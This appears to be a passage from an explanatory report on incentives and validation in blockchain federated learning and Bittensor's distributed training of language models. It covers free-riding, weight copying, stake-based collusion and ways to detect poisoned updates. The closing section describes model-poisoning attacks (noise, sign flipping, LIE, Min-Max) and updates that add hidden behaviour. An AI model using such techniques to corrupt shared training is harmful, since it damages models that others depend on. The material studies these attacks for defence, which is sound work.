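Suppose a free-rider skips training and labels the images with the shared model, which is right 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of its partner's, it agrees with an honest client on 78% of images and earns 0.28, an eighth less than an honest client would. Two free-riders paired together give identical labels and earn 0.5 each. Once more than about 15% of clients free-ride, doing so pays better on average than honest work, even if training costs nothing. The hashes don't prevent this, because free-riders using the same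 model give the same answers without copying each other.

Rewarding agreement also penalises unusual participants. Clinic C's model may be the only one that recognises a rare disease, but C would still lose money whenever it disagreed with A or B.

Witt and colleagues present a concept without an implementation and list several open problems. The scoring rules they consider need full information about the distribution of the data, and the table of correlations between answers takes too much computation to calculate on the fly. They also leave open who combines the updates, although they suggest a random draw or a majority vote.

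### Letting participants choose a contract

Contract theory deals with buyers who can't see the quality of what they are buying. The buyer offers several contracts, designed so that each type of participant prefers the one meant for it, instead of measuring everyone first.

For example, a buyer offers 45 tokens for a large contribution and 20 for a small one. A well-equipped clinic would spend 30 on the large contribution and 10 on the small one, so it takes the large contract and earns 15 rather than 10. A poorly equipped clinic would spend 60 or 15, so only the small contract is worth taking. If the buyer raised the price of a small contribution to 30, the well-equipped clinic would earn 20 from it, so it would hide its abilities and take the small contract.

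*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, which caps how much stake counts, uses contracts that each specify a contribution, a deposit and a reward. The contracts must be individually rational, meaning that nobody loses money by accepting the one meant for them, and incentive compatible, meaning that nobody gains by choosing one meant for another type of participant.

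The derivation of the best contract drops the second condition. It assumes that nobody breaks the rules and considers a single participant, who has no other type's contract to choose. In the resulting contract, the participant contributes as much as it can and the reward exactly covers its costs. An honest participant therefore makes no profit, so a cheat who collects any reward without doing the work does better unless penalties cancel the gain.

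The paper then simulated 100 participants, 15 of them malicious, over 90 rounds without training a model. Honest participants received random contribution scores around 7 out of 10, while malicious ones followed a fixed schedule of inflated scores and zero contributions. The system could not detect inflated scores, and malicious participants out-earned honest ones in the first rounds. It had caught 12 of the 15 by the eighth round, after they stopped contributing.

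Over the whole simulation, honest participants together earned 8.38 times as much as malicious ones, which the paper presents as evidence that its incentives work. But there were 5.67 times as many honest participants, so a malicious participant earned, on average, about two-thirds as much as an honest one without having to train. If training costs more than about a third of an honest participant's earnings, cheating was more profitable.

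### When does a deposit make honest work pay?

A network can also require a deposit that participants lose if validators reject their work. Let $R$ be the reward for an accepted update, $D$ the deposit and $c$ the cost of training. Validators accept a cheat's update with probability $p$ and wrongly reject an honest one with probability $f$. Assume that cheating costs nothing, which is nearly true for a free-rider, who can imitate an update by subtracting one recent shared model from another.

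An honest participant earns $R$ with probability $1-f$, loses $D$ with probability $f$ and always pays for training. A cheat earns $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise loses $D$. Honest work pays better if

$$(1-f)R - fD - c > pR - (1-p)D$$

Collecting the terms in $R$ and $D$ gives

$$(1-f-p)(R+D) > c$$

The sum $R+D$ is how much more a participant receives if an update is accepted than if it is rejected. The factor $1-f-p$ is the rate at which validators accept honest updates minus the rate at which they accept cheating ones. If $f+p$ is 1 or more, validators accept cheating updates at least as often as honest ones, so the left side is zero or negative and no deposit can help.

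An honest participant also has the option of staying away. It joins only if it expects at least to break even, which limits the deposit to

$$D \le \frac{(1-f)R - c}{f}$$

The table shows both limits for a reward of 10 tokens and a training cost of 6.

| Honest work rejected ($f$) | Cheats accepted ($p$) | Deposit must exceed | Honest participants accept at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | No deposit needed | 70 |
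| 10% | 40% | 2 | 30 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 40% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 60% | No deposit is enough | 0 |

The two rows that require a deposit of more than 10 differ in who bears the validators' mistakes. When validators reject 10% of honest work, participants tolerate the deposit easily. When they reject 30%, an honest participant would lose money with any deposit above 3.3 tokens, so a deposit large enough to deter cheats drives it away. The network could raise the reward instead. Both conditions can hold only if

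$$R > c\,\frac{1-p}{1-f-p}$$

which is 12 tokens in that case, or twice the cost of training. Clinics with unusual data are the first to leave, because validators are more likely to reject their updates. No deposit could make up for VBFL's near-total rejection of honest updates on unevenly distributed data.

The inequality assumes that a cheat cares only about tokens. If someone gains $G$ from getting a poisoned update into the model, the right side becomes $c + pG$. With a gain of 100 tokens and the rates in the table's second row, the deposit has to exceed 82 tokens, but honest participants accept a deposit of only 30. Deposits also do little against A's second account, because its updates are genuine and its owner gets both deposits back.

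### Three systems from 2026

DICE, the system that splits checking into a tree of tasks, applies deposits to its validators. Lin and colleagues worried that a validator might submit wrong results on purpose, because the dispute gives it extra time to complete tasks and earn more. For each such submission, the system therefore destroys part of the validator's deposit:

$$\text{penalty} = \epsilon + \frac{N_{CF}}{N_{VA}} \cdot VR$$

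Here $\epsilon$ is a fixed amount, $VR$ is the round's total reward for validators, and the fraction is the share of tasks that the dispute affects. Suppose the validators share 100 tokens and a dispute affects 10 of 40 tasks. Then 25 tokens of rewards are still open after the dispute, so a group that provoked it can gain at most 25 tokens and loses more than that for each false result. The minimum deposit always covers the largest possible penalty for one false result.

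The penalty is only slightly larger than the possible gain, so it deters cheating only if the committee nearly always catches it. Lin and colleagues derive a very low probability of error if honest validators hold more than two-thirds of the stake and all compute in exactly the same way. To encourage honesty, DICE keeps deposits and rewards locked until a validator correctly completes a set number of further tasks. Honest validators' money also stays locked if customers stop posting tasks.

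By default, DICE ties trainers' pay only loosely to their contributions. Each trainer's share of the reward pool is proportional to $1 + \gamma s$, where $s$ is its share of the total contribution and $\gamma$ is a setting. With ten trainers and $\gamma = 1$, a trainer that contributes 40% of the total gets 12.7% of the pool, and one that contributes almost nothing still gets 9.1% if its update passes. By registering a second account, the latter would get 8.3% for each account, or 16.7% in total. DICE can adopt base weights from another payment scheme, which would change these figures. The experiments cover computational overhead, model quality and resistance to malicious participants, but the argument that provoking disputes is unprofitable rests on formulas that assume validators weigh the penalty against the reward.

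*SCOPE-FL* (Ghazi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines Shapley values with a method for assigning pupils to schools. Clients rank servers by pay and connection speed, and servers rank clients by contribution, price and speed. Each client and server then points to its top choice. Whenever the pointers form a loop, the clients in it get the servers they point to, and the rest repeat the process. Ghazi and colleagues show that a client can't get a better server by lying about its ranking.

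That guarantee does not cover prices. A client's pay is the midpoint between the price it asks and the price the server offers, multiplied by its contribution relative to the average. If the server offers 10 tokens and a client with an average contribution asks for 30 instead of 10, its pay rises from 10 to 20. Asking for more also lowers the client's place in the server's ranking, but the theorem takes that ranking as given, so it does not show whether the higher price is worth the risk.

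Each server calculates Shapley values only for its own clients, by one-round reconstruction. With four clients per server, each server evaluates 16 groups, or 160 across all ten servers, rather than a million billion for all 50 clients at once. But if clinics A and B hold the same data and work for different servers, neither server detects the duplication, and both clinics get full credit instead of sharing it.

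Ghazi and colleagues simulated 50 clients and ten servers on one 2016 laptop, with invented network delays. After about 40 rounds on CIFAR-10 colour photographs, SCOPE-FL reached about 76% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best rival method of matching clients to servers and 37% for random assignment. The gap to random assignment is surprisingly large, since both methods had places for 40 of the 50 clients and the data varied only mildly between clients. The evaluation also compares rewards, delays and blockchain costs, but no simulated client lies about its preferences or asks for an inflated price, so the evidence for honest behaviour is the theorem about rankings.

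*FWEB3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the most practical of the three, lets people train in an ordinary web browser and includes both Shapley and leave-one-out scoring. The researchers ran 100 rounds on a public Ethereum test network with 21 rented computers in several regions, one acting as the customer and 20 as trainers. An average round took 153 seconds, of which training took 56%, blockchain transactions 21%, and combining and scoring the updates 19%. At Ethereum's prices in February 2026, the transactions would have cost about $0.58 per round, or about $58 for the whole run.

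These figures show that automatic payment is affordable for a group of that size, but they don't show whether the payments encourage good work. Every trainer held an equal, random share of the same images, so a fair rule would have paid them all about the same. The computers also ran the software as intended, and nobody tried to earn more than their share.

By default, FWeb3 also lets the customer who pays for the training calculate the trainers' scores. The smart contract divides the money according to those scores but can't verify them, so a customer could give a useful trainer too low a score. Yan and colleagues assume an honest customer in this mode and point out that dissatisfied trainers can leave. The system also supports a committee whose members calculate the scores independently and accept the majority's result. In Yan and colleagues' tests, using a committee took longer than relying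 on the customer alone, and the delay grew with the size of the committee.

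## What happens when stake-weighted scoring pays for training on a live network?

Participants in the tests of the payment systems above ran the software as intended or followed a script. Bittensor is a permissionless blockchain that pays strangers in a currency they can sell, so they have good reason to look for weaknesses. It is divided into subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts, storing files or training a model. Its currency, TAO, had a market value of about $2.1 billion in April 2025.

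Training on Bittensor is meant to pool computing power that would otherwise require a data centre, whereas federated learning proper is meant to keep participants' records private. Bittensor participants still train separately and send in updates, but they usually train on public web text, and the system tells each of them which part to use. Public data makes cheating easier to detect, because validators can load the text a participant was supposed to train on, and honest updates computed from similar text resemble one another. In a network of hospitals, validators cannot load the records or rely on honest updates being similar.

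### From scores to payments

Bittensor calls the participants who do the work "miners", although they don't produce blocks, and calls the validators' scores "weights". The owner of a subnet decides what its miners do and how validators should judge them, using software that runs outside the blockchain. The blockchain only converts scores into payments, once every 360 blocks (72 minutes), a period called a tempo. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), a subnet's miners share 41% of its new tokens, its validators and the people who lend them stake share another 41%, and the owner gets 18%.

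Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* specifies the conversion. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. For each miner $j$, the rule then finds a benchmark, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support:

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \kappa\Big\}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the score that validator $i$ gives miner $j$, $S_i$ is the validator's share of the stake, and $\kappa$ is normally 0.5. The rule lowers any score above the benchmark to the benchmark, then sums each miner's scores, weighted by the validators' stake. The network pays miners in proportion to these totals.

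Suppose validators A, B and C hold 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 of the stake and score a miner at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Only C, with 0.20 of the stake, gives the miner a score as high as 0.9. B and C, who together hold 0.55, both give it at least 0.4, so the benchmark is 0.4. C's score drops to 0.4, and the miner's stake-weighted total falls from 0.41 to 0.31. The table adds a second miner, who receives the rest of each validator's score.

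| Validator | Stake | Miner 1: score, then after clipping | Miner 2: score, then after clipping | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.2, then 0.2 | 0.8, then 0.6 | 44% |
| B | 0.35 | 0.4, then 0.4 | 0.6, then 0.6 | 43% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.9, then 0.4 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 12% |
| Total weighted by stake | | 0.41, then 0.31 | 0.59, then 0.50 | |

Miner 1 ends up with 0.31 of a combined 0.81, which is 38% of the miners' pay. Without clipping it would have received 41%.

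Clipping lowers high scores but never raises low ones, so a minority can still hurt a miner by scoring it unfairly low (bad-mouthing). If A gave miner 1 nothing, the benchmark would stay at 0.4, but the miner's total would fall to 0.22. A would also lose, because it would earn nothing from miner 1 and the rule would clip the extra score it gave miner 2.

The rule depends on no validator holding more than half of the stake. Suppose A holds 0.60, B 0.25 and C 0.15, with the same scores as before. Only 0.40 of the stake now supports a score of 0.4, so the benchmark for miner 1 is A's score of 0.2. A validator with more than half of the stake always sets the benchmark alone, because its own score has enough support and no higher score can.

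Such a validator can also reduce what honest validators earn. Suppose A gives a score of 0.9 to an accomplice that does no work and 0.1 to an honest miner, while B and C give the honest miner the full score of 1. The accomplice collects 84% of the miners' pay, and A collects 94% of the validators' pay. B and C hold 40% of the stake but share the remaining 6%, because the rule treats their accurate scores as exaggerations.

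### Bonds and the 40% attack

The last column of the table comes from bonds, which record how much each validator has backed each miner. A validator's new bond to a miner is its share of the miner's total after clipping. For miner 1, B contributed 0.14 of the 0.31, so its new bond is 45%. The chain then averages bonds over time, typically taking 10% of the new bond and 90% of the old one, and pays each validator its bonds multiplied by the miners' earnings. A validator that recognises a good miner early therefore already holds a large bond when the others start backing it too. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a newer version in which each bond adjusts at its own rate.

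Once the scores have been steady for long enough, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake multiplied by the part of its scores that remains after clipping. B keeps all of its scores, while A keeps 0.8 and C keeps 0.5. This assumes the default setting, which applies clipping fully to bonds. Bittensor calls the penalty slashing, but it reduces a validator's income, not its deposit.

Honest validators also need more than a bare majority of the stake. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, including 64 validators, in which a colluding minority gave high scores to its own miners. Because payments add to stake, the simulations measured how much of the useful work the honest side had to do to keep 60% of the stake. It had to do 60% of the work if honest validators agreed perfectly, 67% if their scores typically varied by 20% around the average, and 73% if they varied by 40%. At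 40% variation, attackers with 40% of the stake who do at least 30% of the useful work can gain a majority over time. Variation of 20% to 40% is typical on real subnets.

The attack works because the benchmark is a median. The attackers hold 40% of the stake and always give their own miners high scores, so they need only another 10% of the total stake to reach half. That is the sixth of the honest stake that scores those miners highest. If honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40% of their average, the benchmark for the attackers' miners is about 39% above the honest average. The benchmark for honest miners, whom the attackers score at zero, is about 39% below the honest average.

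### Copying other validators' scores

Evaluating miners takes computing power, and for a long time anyone could see the results on the chain. A validator could skip the work and submit the stake-weighted median of the others' scores. In the example, it would submit 0.4 and 0.6 and lose nothing to clipping. Per token of stake, it would earn a quarter more than A and twice as much as C, both of which evaluated the miners themselves. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, says that many large validators copied this way and earned more than any honest validator. If most validators copied, only a few would still judge the miners. Peer prediction has a similar weakness because it also pays for agreement.

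The main remedy is to hide the scores temporarily. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, proposed that validators first submit a hash of their scores and reveal the scores later. It tested this on about two days of real data from 30 subnets, adding an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake. Hiding the scores for up to 19 tempos (about 23 hours) pushed the copier's pay per token below the median validator's on 20 of the 30 subnets.

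Even on those 20, copying earned at least as much as lending the stake to an honest validator, which is the alternative for a token holder who doesn't want to evaluate miners. The validator keeps 18% of the earnings by default, so copying is worse than lending only if it earns less than 82% of what an honest validator earns, and it did not fall that low on any subnet. On five of the subnets where hiding worked, the copier still earned about 95% of the median. These figures leave out the cost of evaluating miners, so an honest validator on those five would be worse off than the copier if evaluation used up more than about 5% of its income.

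Hiding scores for longer also means the network takes longer to recognize new miners, who risk losing their places before their scores appear. On most subnets, hiding scores for more than five tempos brought little further benefit.

Opentensor's second proposal, "liquid alpha", changes how quickly bonds follow new scores, depending on how highly the validators rate each miner. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) simulated a copier whose scores were five rounds out of date. When one miner's score suddenly rose by 0.5, liquid alpha cut the copier's earnings in the fifth round from 0.0071 to 0.0053. When the score rose by only 0.1, it cut them by 6%, and from the eighth round on it helped the copier. On eight real subnets, liquid alpha shortened the hiding period needed to make copying less profitable than honest validation, for example from 15 tempos to 7.

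Bittensor now encrypts validators' scores with a time lock and reveals them automatically after a set number of tempos. A validator that copies others' scores therefore has to use old ones, which hurts it only if the miners' ranking has changed since. Bittensor concedes that hiding scores can't prevent copying where rankings barely change, and it advises owners to design subnets in which miners must keep improving. Training fits this advice fairly well because participants must produce new updates every round.

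### Who holds the stake

The benchmark is only as independent as the people who hold the stake. Lui and Sun, who work for FLock, a rival network, collected 6.66 million daily records of the stake, pay and performance scores of 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. For each subnet, they measured how concentrated the stake was and how few wallets it would take to control 51% of it.

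In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets controlled 51% of the stake. These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because miners can earn without holding stake, which adds to the number of nearly empty wallets. But even among validators, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets.

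Lui and Sun also calculated the correlations between stake, performance and pay in each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities always rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and pay | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and pay | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

One analysis of Bittensor concludes that stake predicts earnings far better than performance does, and that the network rewards quality too little. For validators, the first finding is right but unsurprising, since the reward formula multiplies stake by agreement, and stake varies far more between wallets than agreement does.

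The figures for miners are weaker evidence. Lui and Sun measure performance by a score called trust, which Bittensor defines as the share of a miner's total that remains after clipping, so it measures how much validators agree about the miner. Miner 1 in the example has a trust of 0.76. A miner that every validator scores at 0.01 has the maximum trust of 1 but earns almost nothing. The weak link between trust and pay therefore doesn't show that good work goes unpaid.

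Miners' stake and pay may also be linked because pay adds to stake, so successful miners would build up more of it. A miner's own stake does not appear in the formula for its pay.

Lui and Sun tested several reforms on the historical data. Including trust in the formula for miners' pay could raise the correlation between trust and pay by up to 0.36, but it would also reward miners whom validators agree are mediocre. Ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, assuming that large holders didn't split their stake over more wallets.

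Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before a major upgrade, so their figures describe the earlier system. Under that system, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the new TAO each subnet received. Each subnet now has its own token, known as alpha, and purchases and sales of that token affect the subnet's share. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* reported 128 subnets in 2026, with about 20% of circulating TAO staked to them. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to change the concentration of stake materially and called for a new study.

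### Gauntlet: scoring updates to a language model

Yuma Consensus combines scores but does not determine how validators arrive at them. For training, Subnet 3 used Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. All participants hold the same copy of the model. In each round, they train on public text, compress their updates and upload them to cloud storage within a short time window. A validator then picks a few participants at random, five per round in the first large run, and measures how much each one's update improves the model:

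$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

$\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta_p$ is participant $p$'s update, $\beta$ is the step size, and $L$ is the loss, or prediction error, on a random sample of text $D$. If the update lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.990, the score is 0.010.

These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a participant whose behavior doesn't change. But within a round, participants that process more text usually score higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant's rating builds up over many matches, so the validator doesn't need to test everyone in every round.

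The second test detects copying. Updates are visible to everyone, so a participant could upload somebody else's. Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text every round and compares how much the update helps on that portion with how much it helps on random text. The participant gets +1 if its update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less, and the validator keeps a running average of these scores. An honest update fits the text it was trained on slightly better, so the participant's average rises above zero, while a copied update does equally well on both texts and the average stays near zero.

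Faster checks cover more participants. They test whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model is still close to the validator's. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so four in a row cut it by about two-thirds.

Gauntlet multiplies the running average by the rating to get the final score. It then subtracts the group's lowest score from each score, squares the results and pays participants in proportion to the squares. Squaring discourages people from registering many accounts. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, one account with ten processors would earn 100 units, while ten accounts with one processor each would earn 10 in total. Under the Shapley value, by contrast, registering extra accounts increased a participant's total reward.

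An owner with two accounts might still get around the copying test by training a single update on both accounts' assigned text and submitting it twice with small alterations. Both copies should do better on their assigned text than on random text, so both would pass. Lidin and colleagues identify duplicate submissions as a problem, but they simulate only a participant that trains on extra data and one whose model has fallen behind.

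Gauntlet averages the updates from the 15 best participants with equal weight. It first scales each update to the same length, which prevents one enormous update from dominating the average, as hospital A's +10 did. Lidin and colleagues justify the scaling by arguing that honest updates should be similar in size because they come from a shared pool of text. They report that scaling greatly reduced the damage from faulty participants, but give no figures, and they concede that some malicious behaviour may go undetected.

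In the first run, which anyone could join, participants trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. But this doesn't show that the network was equally efficient, because participants could process as much text as they liked. Lidin and colleagues estimate that they processed 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in total, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

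### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported a run with a model 60 times as large, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained for 20 minutes at a time, then compressed its update by a factor of more than 146. Exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections took about 70 seconds per round, so the processors spent about 94.5% of the time training.

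The table compares the model's accuracy, in percent, with that of INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that approved participants trained over the internet, and two models trained in data centres.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
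| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |

Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as K2 and slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the run roughly matched data-centre models that were several years old. The models also differ in training data and methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

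On average, only 24.4 participants were active at a time, and 16.9 had their updates included, where up to 20 could be. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants over the run, based on account numbers that can change hands. No one needed permission to join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which rules out almost all individuals.

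The design also leaves important decisions to a few validators. Several validators can score participants, and Yuma Consensus sets the pay from the stake-weighted median of their scores. But in the 2025 version, the validator with the most stake alone supplied the list of the 15 participants whose updates entered the model, as well as the saved copies of the model from which newcomers start. Participants who ignored the list would drift from that validator's model, fail the synchronisation check and lose pay. The median therefore protected the payments but not the model. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification that a later version could remove, but the report on Covenant-72B still describes a validator that selects the updates and broadcasts its choice.

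The organisers also chose the training text and adjusted the learning rates during the run, once because fewer participants joined than expected and once because progress had stalled. All updates passed through one company's cloud storage. The network therefore decentralised computing and payments more than control of training.

### Covenant's departure

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the run, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of punishing the company by suspending payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its community channels and selling tokens during conflicts. Dare also alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the three people who jointly approve upgrades to the network. TAO's price fell by 15% within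 two hours.

Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, replied the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he could not suspend payments and had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets weren't running. He said the sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He did not respond to the claim about the three signatories.

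It is unclear from either account who was at fault, but Steeves's version shows how the 2025 upgrade works in practice. Selling a subnet's tokens reduces the payments it receives, so a large holder can cut a training project's budget without any special powers. Relying on three signatories is a separate weakness, because whoever controls them can change the rules that everyone else's stake is supposed to enforce.

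Covenant's exit hurt investors as well. TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction* reports that the founder sold subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, roughly $11 million at that week's prices. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* explains that the departed owner also kept receiving the owner's 18% of the subnet's payments, because the chain had no way to replace an owner's key.

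Steeves responded with a mechanism called conviction, under which people compete for ownership of a subnet by locking up its tokens. In the first proposal, described in BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), a check every 30 days gives ownership to the holder with the highest running average of locked tokens, starting with Covenant's three former subnets. This would let a subnet replace an owner who walks away, but anyone who bought and locked enough tokens could also gain control of the scoring rules, because the owner decides how validators should judge miners.

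In *Conviction Will Be Quiet*, Manifold Labs, a Bittensor developer, expects few takeovers under the later Conviction rules. The rules apply only to subnets more than a year old, and a challenger must publicly lock up 10% of the stake for two months before a takeover, which gives the owner plenty of warning. Conviction was one part of a larger plan. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that Steeves intended to move the network's governance onto the chain in the summer of 2026 and then dissolve the Opentensor Foundation.

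Covenant-72B remained available after the split because its developers had released the model and its saved copies under an open licence. Dare said the company would continue decentralised training outside Bittensor.

### IOTA and FLock

Gauntlet requires every participant to hold the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes a design for Bittensor's Subnet 9 that splits the model into layers and gives each miner only some of them. Miners process text in sequence, each sending its results to the next, so people with ordinary graphics cards could help train a very large model. The subnet's previous system had miners train whole models separately and paid only the winner, which encouraged them not to share their models.

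IOTA's validators repeat a miner's calculations to check that the results match. Miners don't know when a validator is watching them, and they earn a fixed amount for each piece of work they process, so a second account earns no more than the payment for the extra work it does. But miners must follow the prescribed method exactly, whereas Gauntlet encourages them to find better ways to train. Quinque and colleagues also developed CLASP, a method based on Shapley values for measuring how much each miner improves the model, but left it out of the first release. A central orchestrator assigns the layers and decides when miners combine their work, so this system also depends on a single coordinator.

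FLock, Lui and Sun's employer, also offers training on private data, for which participants lock up deposits. This is closer to true federated learning, but validators can't run the checks that Gauntlet and IOTA rely on. If only the participant may see the text, a validator can't assign it, compare an update's effect on it with the update's effect on random text, or repeat the calculation. A deposit can't replace these checks, because it deters cheating only if validators can tell false updates from honest ones.

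## Can validators tell a poisoned update from an honest but unusual one?

Deposits, votes, reputations and committees all depend on validators recognising bad work. A validator has only the update, its own records and sometimes other participants' updates to go by. An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant, such as the only clinic that treats a rare disease.

### Testing an update on data

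A validator can test an update by applying it to the model and measuring accuracy on its own data, as committee members do in BFLC, the design by Li and colleagues, but this test can rank a poisoned update above an honest one. Suppose a validator holds 100 images, two of which show a rare disease. The current model labels 90% of the common images correctly and always misses the disease, so it scores 88.2%. With Clinic C's honest update, the model labels both disease images correctly, but its accuracy on common images drops to 85%, so the score falls to 85.3%. An attacker's update that adds hidden behaviour without changing how the model labels ordinary images still scores 88.2%.

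VBFL's validators instead compare a worker's model with a benchmark that they train on their own data. In LBFL (Lightweight Blockchained Federated Learning), a 2024 design, a committee of validators trains the benchmark for one epoch on a smaller set of data. Abed and colleagues explain that such benchmarks fail on uneven data because training fits them to the validator's own mix of classes. A worker with a different mix therefore scores lower on the validator's images even if it trained perfectly.

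A test set that everyone shares would remove this mismatch, but somebody would have to supply labelled records, and hospitals mostly can't release theirs.

### Comparing updates with one another

Robust aggregation needs no test data. It replaces the plain average with a statistic that a few extreme updates cannot move far. Suppose seven hospitals send these changes to a parameter: 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, −0.5 and 10. The 10 comes from an attacker, and the −0.5 comes from an honest hospital with unusual patients. The plain average is 1.51, but the average without the attacker's update is 0.1.

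- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 0.2.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives 0.22.
- Krum picks the single update closest to its nearest neighbours, here one of the hospitals that sent 0.2.

All three stop the 10, but they also ignore the −0.5. If the attacker had also sent −0.5, validators could not tell from the numbers which of the two hospitals was honest.

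The rules also have practical limits. Someone has to hold all the updates from a round, and Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of attackers. None of the rules records who sent a bad update. *TITAN-FedAnil+* (Hadi, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) avoids the estimate by having validators group similar updates and discard the small groups, but this could also discard honest updates from a few clinics with unusual patients.

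The usual guarantees for robust aggregation assume that honest updates lie close together. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that honest updates can form several separate groups when data is uneven across clients. Krum may then choose from different groups in different rounds, or pick an attacker's update that lies between them. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested several robust rules on CIFAR-10 images with three malicious clients out of ten. On strongly uneven data, the worst-case accuracy of existing rules was often no better than random guessing, about 10%. The paper's own rule, which also uses the dissimilarity between updates, did better.

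Using more updates doesn't necessarily recover the accuracy Krum loses by discarding them. García-Márquez and colleagues tested Bulyan, which in their version averages the five updates with the best Krum scores. Without an attack on CIFAR-10, it reached about 80% accuracy, which was lower than Krum's. The loss also depends on the task. Krum lost only one to four points on the smile task, probably because one person's photographs can include both smiling and unsmiling faces.

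### PoCQ's test of size and direction

In PoCQ, the system by Abed and colleagues that draws its leader by reputation, each validator checks only some of the updates. The hash of the previous block assigns each worker four to six validators. The work is spread evenly, so each validator receives about four to six updates. It judges each one by comparing it with the others it received and with its own.

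The first test measures size. The model in the study has four weight matrices, which are blocks of parameters that roughly correspond to its layers. For each matrix $\ell$, the validator divides the length (norm) of worker $i$'s change by the median length among the comparison updates:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{i,\ell} \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_k \lVert \Delta_{k,\ell} \rVert}$$

A ratio above 2.5 or below 0.1 counts as a warning, and the update fails if at least two of the four matrices produce warnings. A hospital with unusual patients might have ratios of 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.8 and pass with one warning, while random noise usually enlarges several matrices at once. The lower limit is meant to catch free-riders who return an almost unchanged model.

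The second test measures direction. The validator takes the coordinate-wise median of the comparison updates and computes its cosine similarity to the worker's update. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The update fails if the similarity is below −0.1. Abed and colleagues set the limit slightly below zero so that an honest update can be unrelated to the others and still pass.

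The validator votes for the update if it passes both tests, and publishes the numbers behind its vote. PoCQ accepts the update if validators holding more than half of the panel's reputation vote for it. The method needs no test data and no extra training.

### Five ways to poison a model

Abed and colleagues attacked PoCQ and its rivals in five ways. Two of the attacks need no information about anyone else's updates:

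- **Noise.** The attacker trains normally, then adds a random number to every parameter.
- **Sign flipping.** The attacker trains normally, then reverses its update, so +0.3 becomes −0.3. Every length stays the same, so a size test cannot notice.

The other three use the honest updates to find a poisoned update that looks normal:

- **LIE ("a little is enough").** The attacker calculates the average and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, then moves slightly away from the average. Suppose the honest changes average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and four attackers among 20 participants each send −0.05. The overall average drops to 0.07, although many honest participants also send values like −0.05.
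- **Min-Max.** The attacker pushes its update as far as possible in a harmful direction, but keeps it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The more the honest participants' data differ, the more room this leaves.
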